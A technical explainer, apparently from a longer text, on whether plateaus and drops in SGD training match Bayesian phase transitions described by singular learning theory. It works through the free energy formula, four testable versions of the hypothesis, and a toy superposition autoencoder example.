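# Do the stages of SGD training track Bayesian phase transitions?

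## Sudden changes in the posterior and in training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training searches for parameter values that give small errors on a set of examples. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, a program computes the loss, a single number that measures the size of the errors, on a small random batch of examples. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. In many small networks, the loss stays almost constant for a long stretch, called a plateau, and then drops within comparatively few steps.

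Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, showed that as the number of data points grows, the probability that a Bayesian assigns to different parameter values can shift abruptly from one kind of solution to another. Whether the sudden changes in SGD training reflect these shifts is an open question.

### Why training stalls and then drops

We can picture the loss as a height above each point in parameter space. A critical point is a parameter where the slope (the gradient) is zero. Critical points include minima, where no nearby parameter has lower loss, and saddles, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. SGD takes steps proportional to the gradient, so it slows down near both.

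A saddle can produce a plateau in the loss during training. Close to a simple saddle, the loss is L₀ + a·u²/2 − b·v²/2, where u is the distance from the saddle along a rising direction and v the distance along a falling one. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies v by 1 + ηb at every step. If ηb = 0.01 and v starts at 0.001, v takes about 694 steps to reach 1. After half that many steps, v is only about 0.03, and since the loss depends on v², it has fallen by only about a thousandth as much as it will have by step 694. On a plot, the loss looks flat and then drops suddenly, although v grows by 1% at every step.

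After the drop, the path may come close to another critical point and stall again. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) describes such a sequence in a very small network, where each drop in the loss accompanies a change in the weights' geometric arrangement. The paper uses the term "dynamical transition" for a move from near one critical point to near another.

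### Prior, posterior and free energy

Bayesian learning has no path and no steps. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters w chosen before any data arrive, and reweights it according to how well each parameter predicts the n data points. Write Lₙ(w) for the average negative log-likelihood of the data, which covers the usual training losses (cross-entropy, and squared error up to constants). The result is the posterior, whose density at w is proportional to

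exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) · φ(w).

Because the exponent contains a factor of n, a difference of 0.01 in average loss changes the relative density of two parameters by a factor of 2.7 at n = 100 and about 22,000 at n = 1,000.

To find how much of the posterior lies in a region of parameter space, one integrates that expression over the region. The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of this integral, so lower free energy means more posterior mass. If two regions differ by 5 in free energy, the lower one holds about 148 times as much. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) expresses the free energy as the expected total training loss under the posterior plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior. A solution can therefore fit the data very well and still have high free energy if the parameters that achieve the fit occupy a tiny part of what the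 prior allowed.

### Singular models and the learning coefficient

The size of that part depends on the shape of the loss around the solution. Classical statistics deals with the convenient case of regular models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and if its Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, is positive definite everywhere. Watanabe (2024) explains in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that the posterior of such a model becomes an ever narrower Gaussian around a single best parameter, and learning amounts to a gradual gain in confidence.

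Neural networks are singular models, not regular ones. In a network with the common ReLU activation, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. This symmetry exists nearly everywhere in parameter space, so it does little to distinguish one solution from another. Other degeneracies depend on the location in parameter space. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect, and the network is equivalent to a smaller one without that neuron. The web page *Phase Transition in Machine Learning* states more generally that a deep network's parameter space contains many smaller models, each at a singularity of the larger one.

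The learning coefficient λ measures this degeneracy. Take a minimum of the loss and a small tolerance ε, and consider the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume scales as ε to the power λ (sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor). Lau and colleagues compare two losses with two parameters each:

- For w₁² + w₂², the parameters within tolerance form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1.
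- For w₁²·w₂⁴, the volume scales as the fourth root of ε, so λ = 1/4.

Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the first volume by a factor of 10,000 but the second by only a factor of 10. A low λ therefore means that many parameter settings do nearly as well as the best one. λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when halving an error that is already small.

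In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, so classical theory can measure complexity by counting parameters. At degenerate minima, λ is lower. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gives the easiest case in the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If a model has ten parameters but the loss near some minimum looks like a sum of only eight squares, the loss doesn't change along the other two directions, and λ is 8/2 = 4 instead of 5. For more complicated singularities, counting squares is not enough, and calculating λ requires algebraic geometry.

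Watanabe's original coefficient describes a whole model and is set by the model's best parameters. The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies the same definition to the neighbourhood of one minimum, which need not be the best one, so it can compare different solutions of the same network. A lower LLC means a simpler solution, in the sense of simpler for this network to implement. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model, w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, in which f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has λ = 1/16 and the identity has λ = 1/2, so the lookup table is simpler by this measure.

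### The free energy formula

The link between λ and the posterior takes only a few lines to see. Let w* minimise the loss on some region. The factor exp(−n·(L(w) − L(w*))) is close to 1 where the loss exceeds its minimum by much less than 1/n, and negligible where it exceeds it by much more. So the integral over the region is roughly exp(−n·L(w*)) times the volume of parameters within ε = 1/n of the minimum, and that volume scales as n to the power −λ. Taking minus the logarithm gives

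F = n·L(w*) + λ·log n + lower-order terms,

with natural logarithms here and throughout. The lower-order terms include one in log log n and one that stays bounded, to which the prior contributes.

That sketch is a heuristic, but Watanabe proved the formula for regions that meet certain conditions. The region must contain in its interior a parameter w* that minimises the population loss there, meaning the average loss over all possible data. The prior must be positive at w*, and no equally good parameter in the region may be more degenerate than w*. The theory also assumes "relatively finite variance", a bound on how much the log-likelihood ratio between w* and other parameters varies across data points. This holds automatically if some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data, and the automatic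 case does not apply to a region whose best parameter still leaves avoidable error. The theorem also requires n to be large, without specifying how large.

Saddles do not meet the first condition. Any region with a saddle in its interior also contains parameters with lower loss, and at large n those parameters determine the region's free energy. Training often stalls at saddles, so we cannot assume that every plateau has a Bayesian counterpart.

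### The critical sample size

We can divide parameter space into regions of this kind, called phases, each dominated by one type of solution. The phase with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Which phase that is can change as n grows, because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n. A crude solution with low λ can therefore have the lowest free energy at small n, until there is enough data for a more accurate one to replace it. Watanabe described these changes, called phase transitions, in section 7.6 of his 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, and his 2024 review describes the posterior jumping from one neighbourhood to another as the sample grows.

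Let phase B have lower loss than phase A but a higher learning coefficient, with a loss gap |ΔL| and a coefficient gap Δλ. Ignore the lower-order terms. The two free energies are equal when n·|ΔL| = Δλ·log n, that is, when

n / log n = Δλ / |ΔL|.

The n that solves this is the critical sample size. If B had both lower loss and lower λ, it would be ahead at every n and there would be nothing to cross. (Strictly, the ratio on the right must exceed e, about 2.72, which is the smallest value n/log n takes for n above 1. A second solution then exists between 1 and e, where a large-n formula has no meaning.)

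If the loss gap is 0.01 and the λ gap is 2, the ratio of the λ gap to the loss gap is 200, and the two phases have equal posterior mass at about n = 1,457. The formula gives phase A about 45 times the posterior mass of B at n = 1,000, and B about 121 times the mass of A at n = 2,000. If these are the only two phases, the posterior goes from 90% in A to 90% in B between roughly 1,200 and 1,700 data points. It is fair to call this a "jump" on a scale of millions of examples, but at any finite n the change is steep but not discontinuous.

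The ignored terms can move the crossing. In the example, the critical sample size rises to about 1,686 if the constant part of B's free energy is 2 higher than A's, and falls to about 1,222 if it is 2 lower. Chen and colleagues conclude from their own model that Δλ/|ΔL| mainly determines the critical sample size, but that the constants can still matter significantly. Sampling noise can also move the crossing. Strictly, the formula's first term contains the loss on the actual sample, and the gap in total loss between two fixed solutions varies between datasets by an amount of order √n. A particular dataset may therefore reach the crossing well before or after the predicted n.

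With more than two phases, two can swap places while a third holds nearly all the posterior. Suppose A, B and C have losses 0.03, 0.02 and 0 above the best achievable, and learning coefficients 2, 4 and 5. A and B still cross at n ≈ 1,457. But C overtakes B at about 282 and A at about 647, so by the time B passes A, both have negligible posterior weight, and samples from the posterior would show only A giving way to C. Chen and colleagues call a swap between any two phases a local transition, and one that changes the dominant phase a global transition. By default, they use "phase transition" to mean the local kind, which makes transitions easier to find by calculation than by sampling.

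### A distribution indexed by n, a path indexed by steps

Training differs from this in what changes and what drives the change. The posterior is a probability distribution over all parameters and changes with n, the amount of data, whereas SGD moves a single point through parameter space as the number of steps increases. In a typical run the dataset does not grow, so n, which drives a Bayesian transition, stays fixed. When n does increase, posterior mass can shift from one region to a distant one without passing through the parameters in between, but SGD has to pass through those parameters and over any barriers there.

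SGD resembles one of the methods used to sample from the posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior of a neural network exactly, so researchers draw samples from it, often with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each SGLD step is a gradient step on a small batch of data plus Gaussian noise, whose variance is matched to the step size so that, for small steps and long runs, the visited parameters are distributed approximately as the posterior. The same method can sample a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power β, the inverse temperature. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, add a term that pulls the sampler back towards a chosen parameter, and estimate the LLC from how far the average loss rises during sampling. SGLD-based estimators take many epochs (passes through the data) to settle, according to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural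 Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a different way to measure local volume. Without the added noise, SGLD is close to ordinary SGD. But SGD's own randomness comes from the choice of batches, and it is not guaranteed to have the form that posterior sampling requires.

The idea of extending phase transitions from n to training became a research programme in 2023. After a joint summit, researchers from singular learning theory and AI alignment proposed developmental interpretability, which aims to understand the computations inside a trained network by studying how its internal structure forms during training, using sudden transitions as landmarks. They conjectured that most of what deep learning papers loosely called phase transitions over training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense. They acknowledged that the two seem different, since a training run is like a single particle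 and physics has no phase transitions of a single particle. They expected a connection because the geometry of the loss determines both the phases of the posterior and the slopes that SGD follows.

A common cause makes a connection plausible but does not establish that the transitions correspond. Murfet, one of the programme's originators, said on the AXRP podcast that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD has no rigorous justification so far, and that one can only make the prediction and test it by experiment. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) still describes the relation between Bayesian phase transitions and stages of SGD training as conjectural. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis of Chen and colleagues is the version of the conjecture that makes a falsifiable claim about individual transitions.

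## Stating the hypothesis so that it can fail

People who link the stages of training to Bayesian phase transitions may be making any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Shared critical points: training stalls near the same critical points that dominate the phases of the posterior.
2. Antecedents: whenever training moves from phase α to phase β, a Bayesian transition from α to β exists at some sample size.
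3. Order: the critical sample sizes of these Bayesian transitions increase in the order in which training makes the moves.
4. A clock: a fixed rule converts training time into sample size, so the critical sample sizes predict when training makes each move.

The antecedent claim is the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis of Chen and colleagues. The four claims need different evidence, and different observations would refute them.

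### Shared critical points

Chen and colleagues expect the critical points to match because the geometry of the loss shapes both the posterior and the path of SGD. That reason applies to almost any network, so we should expect plateaus to match phases even if SGD transitions and Bayesian transitions are unrelated.

The claim would be false for a network that repeatedly stalls near parameters that do not dominate any phase at any sample size. Saddle points are the most likely candidates because they do not meet the conditions of the free energy formula.

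A tester has to decide in advance how close to a phase counts as being in it. Elliott and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to move around a small grid for rewards. They assign an agent to a phase if the distance between its policy (its probabilities of choosing each action) and that phase is at most 15% of the maximum. They report that other cutoffs within a certain range barely change when the transitions occur.

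### An antecedent for every dynamical transition

Chen and colleagues state that the two kinds of transition need not be related. They hypothesize only that transitions in training have counterparts in the posterior. A Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two regions of parameter space involved are far apart or separated by a high barrier, and the toy autoencoder they studied has one Bayesian transition that they never saw SGD make. Finding another such case would not refute the hypothesis.

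As formally stated, the hypothesis covers every transition in neural network training, so a single dynamical transition without a Bayesian antecedent would refute it. The sentence introducing it, however, expects antecedents only for "many" transitions. Anyone testing that weaker version would have to say what fraction of exceptions would refute it.

Whether an antecedent exists is a question about one equation. Write ΔL, Δλ and Δc for the changes in loss, learning coefficient and constant term from the earlier phase to the later one. The free energies are equal when

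n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc = 0.

Training has lowered the loss, so ΔL is negative. If the constants are equal, the two phases' free energies cross at large n only if Δλ is positive. The clearest counterexample would therefore be a transition in which both the loss and the learning coefficient fall, because the later phase would then have the lower free energy at every n.

The constants can make an apparent counterexample consistent with the hypothesis. For example, if ΔL = −0.004, Δλ = −1 and Δc = 8, the equation has a solution at n ≈ 465. With a Gaussian prior centred at zero, the constant includes the squared length of the weight vector divided by twice the prior variance. If the squared length is 16 greater in the later phase, a prior variance of 1 therefore gives Δc = 8. A variance of 4 gives Δc = 2 and moves the crossing to n ≈ 7, where a large-n formula is meaningless. Elliott and colleagues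 also note that changing the prior in the two regions can delay a Bayesian transition or eliminate it. Someone who may choose the prior after seeing the training run can find an antecedent for many transitions that would otherwise lack one, so the hypothesis has to specify the prior from the start.

Phase boundaries matter for the same reason. In every run, Elliott and colleagues saw the estimated learning coefficient fall gradually during the last phase, while the agent's policy hardly changed. They treat this as movement within a phase. If we counted it as a transition, it would have no antecedent, because complexity falls while performance stays the same.

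### Why order is weak evidence

The loss alone can explain why training and the posterior might pass through the same phases in the same order, so this agreement would not be strong evidence of a connection.

Training moves from plateaus with high loss to plateaus with low loss, and so does the posterior as n grows. If we ignore the constants and divide the free energy by log n, we get x·L + λ, where x = n/log n. The dominant phase minimises this sum. As x grows, the loss gets more weight, so only a phase with lower loss can replace the dominant one. Any two processes that visit the same phases and always lower the loss must therefore visit them in the same order, even if they have nothing else in common.

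The order of the critical sample sizes is a stricter test, because it depends on how much complexity each reduction in loss costs. Consider four phases with these learning coefficients and losses: A (2, 0.010), B (4, 0.006), C (6, 0.005) and D (8, 0.001). Every pair has a critical sample size:

| Transition | λ gap | Loss gap | Critical sample size | Dominant phase at that n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
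| A → B | 2 | 0.004 | 4,168 | A and B tie |
| C → D | 2 | 0.004 | 4,168 | A and B tie |
| A → D | 6 | 0.009 | 5,774 | B |
| A → C | 4 | 0.005 | 7,094 | B and D tie |
| B → D | 4 | 0.005 | 7,094 | B and D tie |
| B → C | 2 | 0.001 | 19,790 | D |

The posterior moves from A to B near n = 4,168 and from B to D near n = 7,094. C never dominates, and even at n = 7,094 it has only about 1/42,000 of the posterior mass of B or D.

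A training run that stalls at A, B, C and D in turn would be consistent with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Each of its three moves has an antecedent, because the free energies of A and B, of B and C, and of C and D all cross in the right direction. But the run would violate the order claim, because the critical sample sizes, in the order of training, are 4,168, 19,790 and 4,168.

The antecedent of B → C is a purely local transition. At n = 19,790, D has more than 10²⁵ times the mass of B or C, so no sampler would reveal it.

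Chen and colleagues derive a general condition for the order of transitions in an appendix. If α → β happens at a smaller sample size than β → γ, it must have the smaller ratio of λ gap to loss gap, because n/log n increases with n (above n ≈ 2.72). Equivalently, each successive transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of added complexity. On a plot of loss against λ, the line connecting the phases in training order must therefore slope downwards less steeply at each step. The condition assumes that the constants are equal.

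In the example, the loss falls by 0.002 per unit of λ from A to B, by 0.0005 from B to C, and by 0.002 from C to D. The sequence A, B, C, D fails the condition because the last step is steeper than the one before it. The sequence A, B, D satisfies the condition, with slopes of 0.002 and 0.00125. On the plot, C lies above the straight line from B to D, which has a loss of 0.0035 at λ = 6. A phase that lies above a line between two others cannot dominate at any n. If C had a loss of 0.003 instead, it would dominate from about n = 5,774 to n = 9,118, and the sequence A, B, C, D would satisfy the condition.

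That version of C would pass only narrowly. If its true learning coefficient were 6.4 instead of 6, it would lie exactly on the line between B and D. A 7% error in the estimated learning coefficient is therefore enough to change whether C passes, so a tester should report how often the condition holds across the range of plausible estimates.

Transitions can also satisfy the condition by chance. If their slopes come in random order, two transitions will satisfy it half the time and three will one time in six. The order may not be random even without a Bayesian explanation, since a procedure that tends to make the largest and easiest improvements first would often produce a flattening curve too.

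### Skipped phases

Training can also skip phases that dominate the posterior. A run that goes straight from A to D skips B, but its transition still has an antecedent at n = 5,774, where B has about 320 times as much posterior mass as A or D. The antecedent hypothesis allows this, and the order claim can't be tested on a run with only one transition. A stricter hypothesis, that every dynamical transition must match a global Bayesian one, would fail here.

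Elliott and colleagues observed skipping. With some settings of the reward discount and the goal's location, none of their agents visited an intermediate policy that was common with other settings. This alone is compatible with the stricter hypothesis, because the settings also change the performance gaps between phases and therefore the posterior. But with one combination of settings, some runs visited the intermediate policy and others skipped it. A single sequence of dominant phases cannot match both kinds of run, although the runs also saw different random data, which may account for some of the variation.

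### Converting training time into sample size

The clock claim must specify how training steps convert to sample size. If any increasing function is allowed, we can fit one to any transitions that occur in the right order, and the clock claim adds nothing to the order claim. Two transitions are enough to test a conversion with one free constant. For example, if sample size is proportional to training steps and a run moves from A to B at step 10,000, it should move from B to D at about step 17,000. A second move at step 50,000 would refute that conversion.

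The most direct conversion is to count examples. After S steps with batches of size B, information from B·S examples has influenced the parameters, so Elliott and colleagues set n = B·S. They present this choice as an attempt to line up the two processes as closely as possible. Their examples are trajectories, which are records of what an agent did in one episode.

Counting examples ignores the learning rate. If the learning rate is small and we halve it, SGD needs about twice as many steps, and so twice as many examples, to reach the same point. The critical sample size does not change, because it depends only on the loss, the model and the prior. A conversion based on B·S therefore needs a correction for the learning rate before we can use it to predict anything across runs.

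Another option is to keep n constant and let training time correspond to an increasing inverse temperature β. Tempering the posterior replaces n with nβ in its exponent, so two phases have equal free energy when N = nβ satisfies N/log N = Δλ/|ΔL|. With n = 50,000, the posterior in the example would move from A to B at β ≈ 0.083 and from B to D at β ≈ 0.142. This reproduces the sequence of transitions without adding data, but it requires a rule for how β depends on training time. The theory of early stopping supplies such a rule for linear regression.

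### Early stopping in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. We can choose the input directions so that they are uncorrelated in the data, and write sᵢ for the variance of the inputs along direction i. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and its time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Starting from zero, gradient flow has by time t fitted a fraction

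1 − exp(−sᵢ·t)

of the least-squares coefficient in direction i.

For a Bayesian with a Gaussian prior centred at zero, the posterior mean after n examples contains a fraction

n·sᵢ / (n·sᵢ + c)

of the same coefficient, where c is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. This is also the solution of ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients to the squared error. The strength of the penalty is c/n, so it weakens as data accumulate.

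Both formulas fit the directions with high variance first. To find the conversion between t and n, we set the two fractions equal, which gives

t = (1/sᵢ)·log(1 + n·sᵢ/c).

The conversion from n to t depends on the variance sᵢ, so each direction needs its own. While n·sᵢ/c is small, t ≈ n/c in every direction. When n·sᵢ/c is large, t grows only as the logarithm of n.

The disagreement can be large. Suppose two directions have variances 1 and 0.01. When gradient flow has fitted 99% of the first, it has fitted 4.5% of the second, whereas a posterior mean that contains 99% of the first already contains about 50% of the second. The two stages would be well separated in training and overlap heavily in the posterior, although their order is the same in both.

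Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, bounded how much this matters for accuracy. They matched each stopping time t to ridge regression with penalty 1/t, which amounts to t = n/c. They proved that the risk of gradient flow (the expected squared distance of its estimate from the true coefficients) is at most 1.6862 times the risk of ridge regression, at every t and for any inputs and true coefficients.

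The proof compares gradient flow with ridge direction by direction, with x = sᵢ·t. Gradient flow leaves a fraction e⁻ˣ unfitted, which is at most the 1/(1 + x) that ridge leaves, so its error from underfitting is no larger. The fraction that gradient flow fits is at most 1.2985 times the fraction that ridge fits, so its error from noise is at most 1.2985², or 1.6862, times ridge's.

If both methods use their best setting and we average over true coefficients that are equally likely to point in any direction, the ratio of their risks lies between 1 and 1.2147. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, Ali and colleagues found a maximum ratio of 1.2164 along the whole path and a ratio of 1.0036 between the two minima.

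These results make early stopping and ridge regression nearly interchangeable for someone who wants accurate estimates, but they don't match training time to ridge penalty in each direction. Risk adds up errors over all directions, so two methods can have similar totals while fitting particular directions at quite different points. Ali and colleagues note that no single calibration makes the two methods fit the same fraction of every direction.

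They also found that gradient flow stopped at time t gives exactly the same answer as Bayesian inference on the same n examples with a Gaussian prior that depends on t. The prior variance in direction i is proportional to (exp(sᵢ·t) − 1)/sᵢ, so the prior loosens as training continues, fastest in the directions with high data variance. In this model, training longer is therefore exactly equivalent to loosening the prior at constant n, but only roughly equivalent to increasing n.

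The rule for the inverse temperature β follows from the rough version. Tempering replaces n with nβ in the Bayesian fraction, so Ali's calibration becomes t = nβ/c, and β rises in proportion to training time.

Linear regression has no plateaus or phase transitions, so it tests only the conversion. Plateaus add a difficulty, because the time to escape a saddle depends on how far from it training starts along the descending direction. In the earlier example, starting ten times closer raises the escape time from about 694 steps to about 926. The critical sample size does not depend on this distance. A clock calibrated with one scale of initial weights should therefore fail with another, unless the conversion accounts for the scale.

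### Stages at a constant number of examples

Bayesian transitions need the sample size n to grow, but most training reuses a fixed dataset many times. Chen and colleagues, for example, saw their dynamical transitions when training on 1,000 examples for 4,500 epochs.

This does not contradict the antecedent and order claims, because neither is about training time. They require free energies to cross at some sample size, which need not be the size of the training set. But defending the claims this way weakens the link between the two processes, since the run may pass through phases whose critical sample sizes are far above or below the amount of data it uses.

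A clock that converts training time into Bayesian sample size could count repeated examples as new ones. Treating m passes over the data as m independent datasets raises the likelihood to the power m, which gives a tempered posterior with inverse temperature β = m. After 4,500 epochs on 1,000 examples, the nominal sample size nβ is 4.5 million. But repeating the same 1,000 examples does not average out their peculiarities. When β is far above 1, the posterior concentrates on the minima of the training loss, which can differ from the minima of the population loss used in the free energy formula. A β that starts near zero and stays below about 1 avoids this problem, but then the conversion cannot be a simple count of examples.

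*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes a more modest approach that needs no conversion. It treats the neighbourhood of each parameter along the training path as a local Bayesian model and studies the network through that model. This is useful for measuring how a network changes during training, but it cannot test whether the moves between checkpoints have antecedents, because it assigns a Bayesian model to every checkpoint by construction.

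### The objection that SGD is not Bayesian inference

Some critics reject the comparison altogether. *My impression of singular learning theory*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, accepts that broad basins may attract SGD, but sees no mechanism that would draw it to the singular points where many such basins intersect. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) concedes that there is little reason in advance to expect a local search on a fixed sample to favour singular solutions, but adds that there is growing empirical evidence that SGD does favour them, including evidence that it moves to more singular solutions at similar loss.

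This evidence is a problem for the antecedent hypothesis. A move to a more singular solution at similar loss lowers λ and leaves L about the same, so the new solution has lower free energy at every n, and the move has no antecedent unless the constants produce one. The move would still be Bayesian in another sense, since training would be moving towards the region that holds more of the posterior at the current n. Refuting the hypothesis would therefore not show that SGD is unrelated to the posterior.

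The hypothesis requires λ to rise when the loss falls, but it also does not require singular points to attract SGD. The starting point may be enough to produce this pattern. A network with very small initial weights begins close to parameters where many neurons have no effect. These parameters are highly degenerate, so λ would rise during training because it started low. Chen and colleagues started one set of runs near a high-loss critical point to see more transitions.

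The theory's defenders concede part of the objection. In the discussion in *my criticism of singular learning theory*, also on LessWrong, one of them admits to some "hand-waving" in moving between training steps and the number of samples. Another participant, who defends parts of the theory, thinks the difference between SGD and sampling matters much more than many people realise. His evidence is that networks trained on modular addition (addition with remainders, as on a clock face) sometimes memorise the examples even though they can learn the general rule. This is a good argument only if the general rule has lower free energy than memorisation at that sample size. With few examples, the posterior itself might favour memorisation, so one would have to measure both free energies.

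The objection has several replies. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) studies the bias of networks towards functions that generalise well, across a range of architectures. It concerns the functions at which training ends up, and agreement between SGD and Bayesian sampling on those would leave open how training reached them. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) argues that if SGD settles locally on a distribution, that distribution is effectively a tempered posterior corrected for which regions SGD can reach. That result covers late training, but the transitions happen before SGD has settled.

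Another reply is that the Bayesian process is only a model of training, and that its predictions matter more than its literal truth. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. One of its predictions is about how much one training example influences the loss on another. If the posterior is split between two phases, part of this influence is proportional to the product of the phases' probabilities. That part is largest when the two phases are equally probable, so influence may peak at a transition. This prediction is more specific than falling loss and rising complexity, and Lee and colleagues found such peaks, along with changes of sign, in a small linear network. However, they also derived the influence in that network directly from its training dynamics, so the peaks do not require a Bayesian explanation.

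Whether training agrees with the posterior can also depend on which runs one keeps. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of how a copying mechanism emerges in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. The theory's predictions agree with networks trained by Adam, a widely used relative of SGD. But the training procedure filters out runs that got stuck in suboptimal minima, and the paper attributes the agreement to this filtering. Given unlimited time, a sampler with any noise eventually leaves such minima, but noiseless training may stay there forever. A stuck run makes no transition, so it cannot refute the antecedent hypothesis. It does count against a clock that predicts a transition by a certain step, so a test of the clock claim has to include stuck runs.

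## Comparing both sides in a toy autoencoder

To compare the two kinds of transition directly, we need a network small enough that we can list its phases, calculate their free energies, sample its posterior and train it many times. Chen and colleagues did all of this for a network with 18 parameters. They found the critical points, predicted a Bayesian transition, checked it by sampling, recorded the transitions in training, and looked for an antecedent of each, which is a good order for later tests to follow.

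### The network and its polygons

The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. The input x consists of six numbers, called features, and the network has two hidden dimensions to store them in. It computes

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This is a version of the toy model of superposition, which researchers use to study how networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

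Such compression works best if features rarely occur together. Chen and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which each example has exactly one nonzero feature, chosen at random, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss L is the squared error summed over the six outputs and averaged over examples.

Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. When feature j has the value x, output i is ReLU(x·(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) + bᵢ), where Wᵢ·Wⱼ is the dot product of two arrows. If the biases are zero, a feature triggers the wrong output only when the two arrows are less than 90° apart. Low-loss solutions therefore spread the arrows out, and the critical points that Chen and colleagues found are regular polygons:

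- The 4-gon has four arrows of length 1 at right angles and reproduces those four features perfectly. It outputs zero for the other two. Each missing feature adds 1/18 to the loss, because it is present one time in six and its average square is 1/3. The total loss is 0.1111.
- The 5-gon has five arrows of length 1.17. Neighbouring arrows are only 72° apart, so they interfere, and biases of −0.28 cancel part of the interference. The loss is 0.0687.
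- The 6-gon represents all six features, with arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62. Its loss is 0.0482, the lowest of the three.

These solutions have variants, which the paper marks with plus and minus signs. A plus means that one feature without an arrow has a bias of 1/12. The network then always outputs 1/12 for that feature, its average value, which lowers the loss by 1/144. A minus means that one corner of a 4-gon is dead because its bias is so negative that its output is never positive. This raises the loss by 1/18. For example, 4⁺⁻ has three working corners, one dead corner, one feature with a constant output of 1/12 and one with an output of zero. Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 such families but do not claim to have found every critical point.

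### Predicting a Bayesian transition

For the 5-gon and 6-gon, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically. Around the 6-gon, the loss rises this way in 17 of the 18 directions, all except rotation of the whole polygon, which doesn't change the loss. So λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth feature has a negative bias and a short or zero arrow, and small changes to the bias or the arrow's two coordinates don't change the loss either. That leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7. In the 5⁺-gon, the sixth bias must be exactly 1/12 and the sixth arrow must have length zero, so those three directions count again and λ is again 8.5.

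The free energy also has a constant term. Chen and colleagues say that this term is not well understood, and they assume that the prior makes the main contribution. Their prior is a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, so it adds half the squared length of the parameter vector:

| Phase | λ | Loss | Prior term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.624 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.628 |
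| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.378 |

Between the 5-gon and the 6-gon, the loss falls by 0.02055, λ rises by 1.5 and the prior term rises by 2.7535. Their free energies are equal when

0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.7535,

which gives n = 601. Without the prior term, the answer would be about 445. Near the crossing, each increase of 1 in the constant delays the transition by about 55 data points.

The predicted change is fairly gradual. If we consider only these two phases, the 5-gon has 90% of the posterior mass at about n = 477, and the 6-gon has 90% at about n = 721.

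The 5⁺-gon does not dominate at any n, because its free energy is higher than the 5-gon's below about n = 1,590 and higher than the 6-gon's above about n = 200.

### Checking the prediction by sampling

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at a range of sample sizes to test whether n = 600 is large enough for the free energy formula to apply. They ran the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which uses gradients to make long moves through parameter space and, given enough time, visits parameters in proportion to their posterior probability.

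For each n, they generated 10 datasets. On each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points, discarded the first 500 iterations of each chain and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gave 3,000 samples per dataset. They then assigned each sample to a phase by counting the positive biases and the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all six arrows.

The samples changed from mostly 5-gons to mostly 6-gons between n = 600 and n = 700, close to the prediction. At n = 1,000, 6-gons were the most common, followed by 5-gons and then 5⁺-gons.

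Smaller versions of the network also behaved as predicted. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss and dominates at every n. With five features, the 5-gon replaces the 4-gon as n grows. The 4⁺-gon never dominates, although it has lower loss than the 4-gon.

The classifier assigns a sample to a polygon even if the sample is far from the matching critical point, so Chen and colleagues also plotted the samples in clusters and inspected examples from each cluster. Above n = 400, the samples were close to known critical points. Below n = 400, the posterior spreads out, high-loss variants of the 4-gon appear, and more samples lie near the boundaries between phases. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the phase frequencies in that range.

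The sampler also becomes unreliable when n is large. At n = 4,000, most chains rarely left the phase they started in, so the measured frequencies mainly reflected the starting points.

### The missing factor of one half

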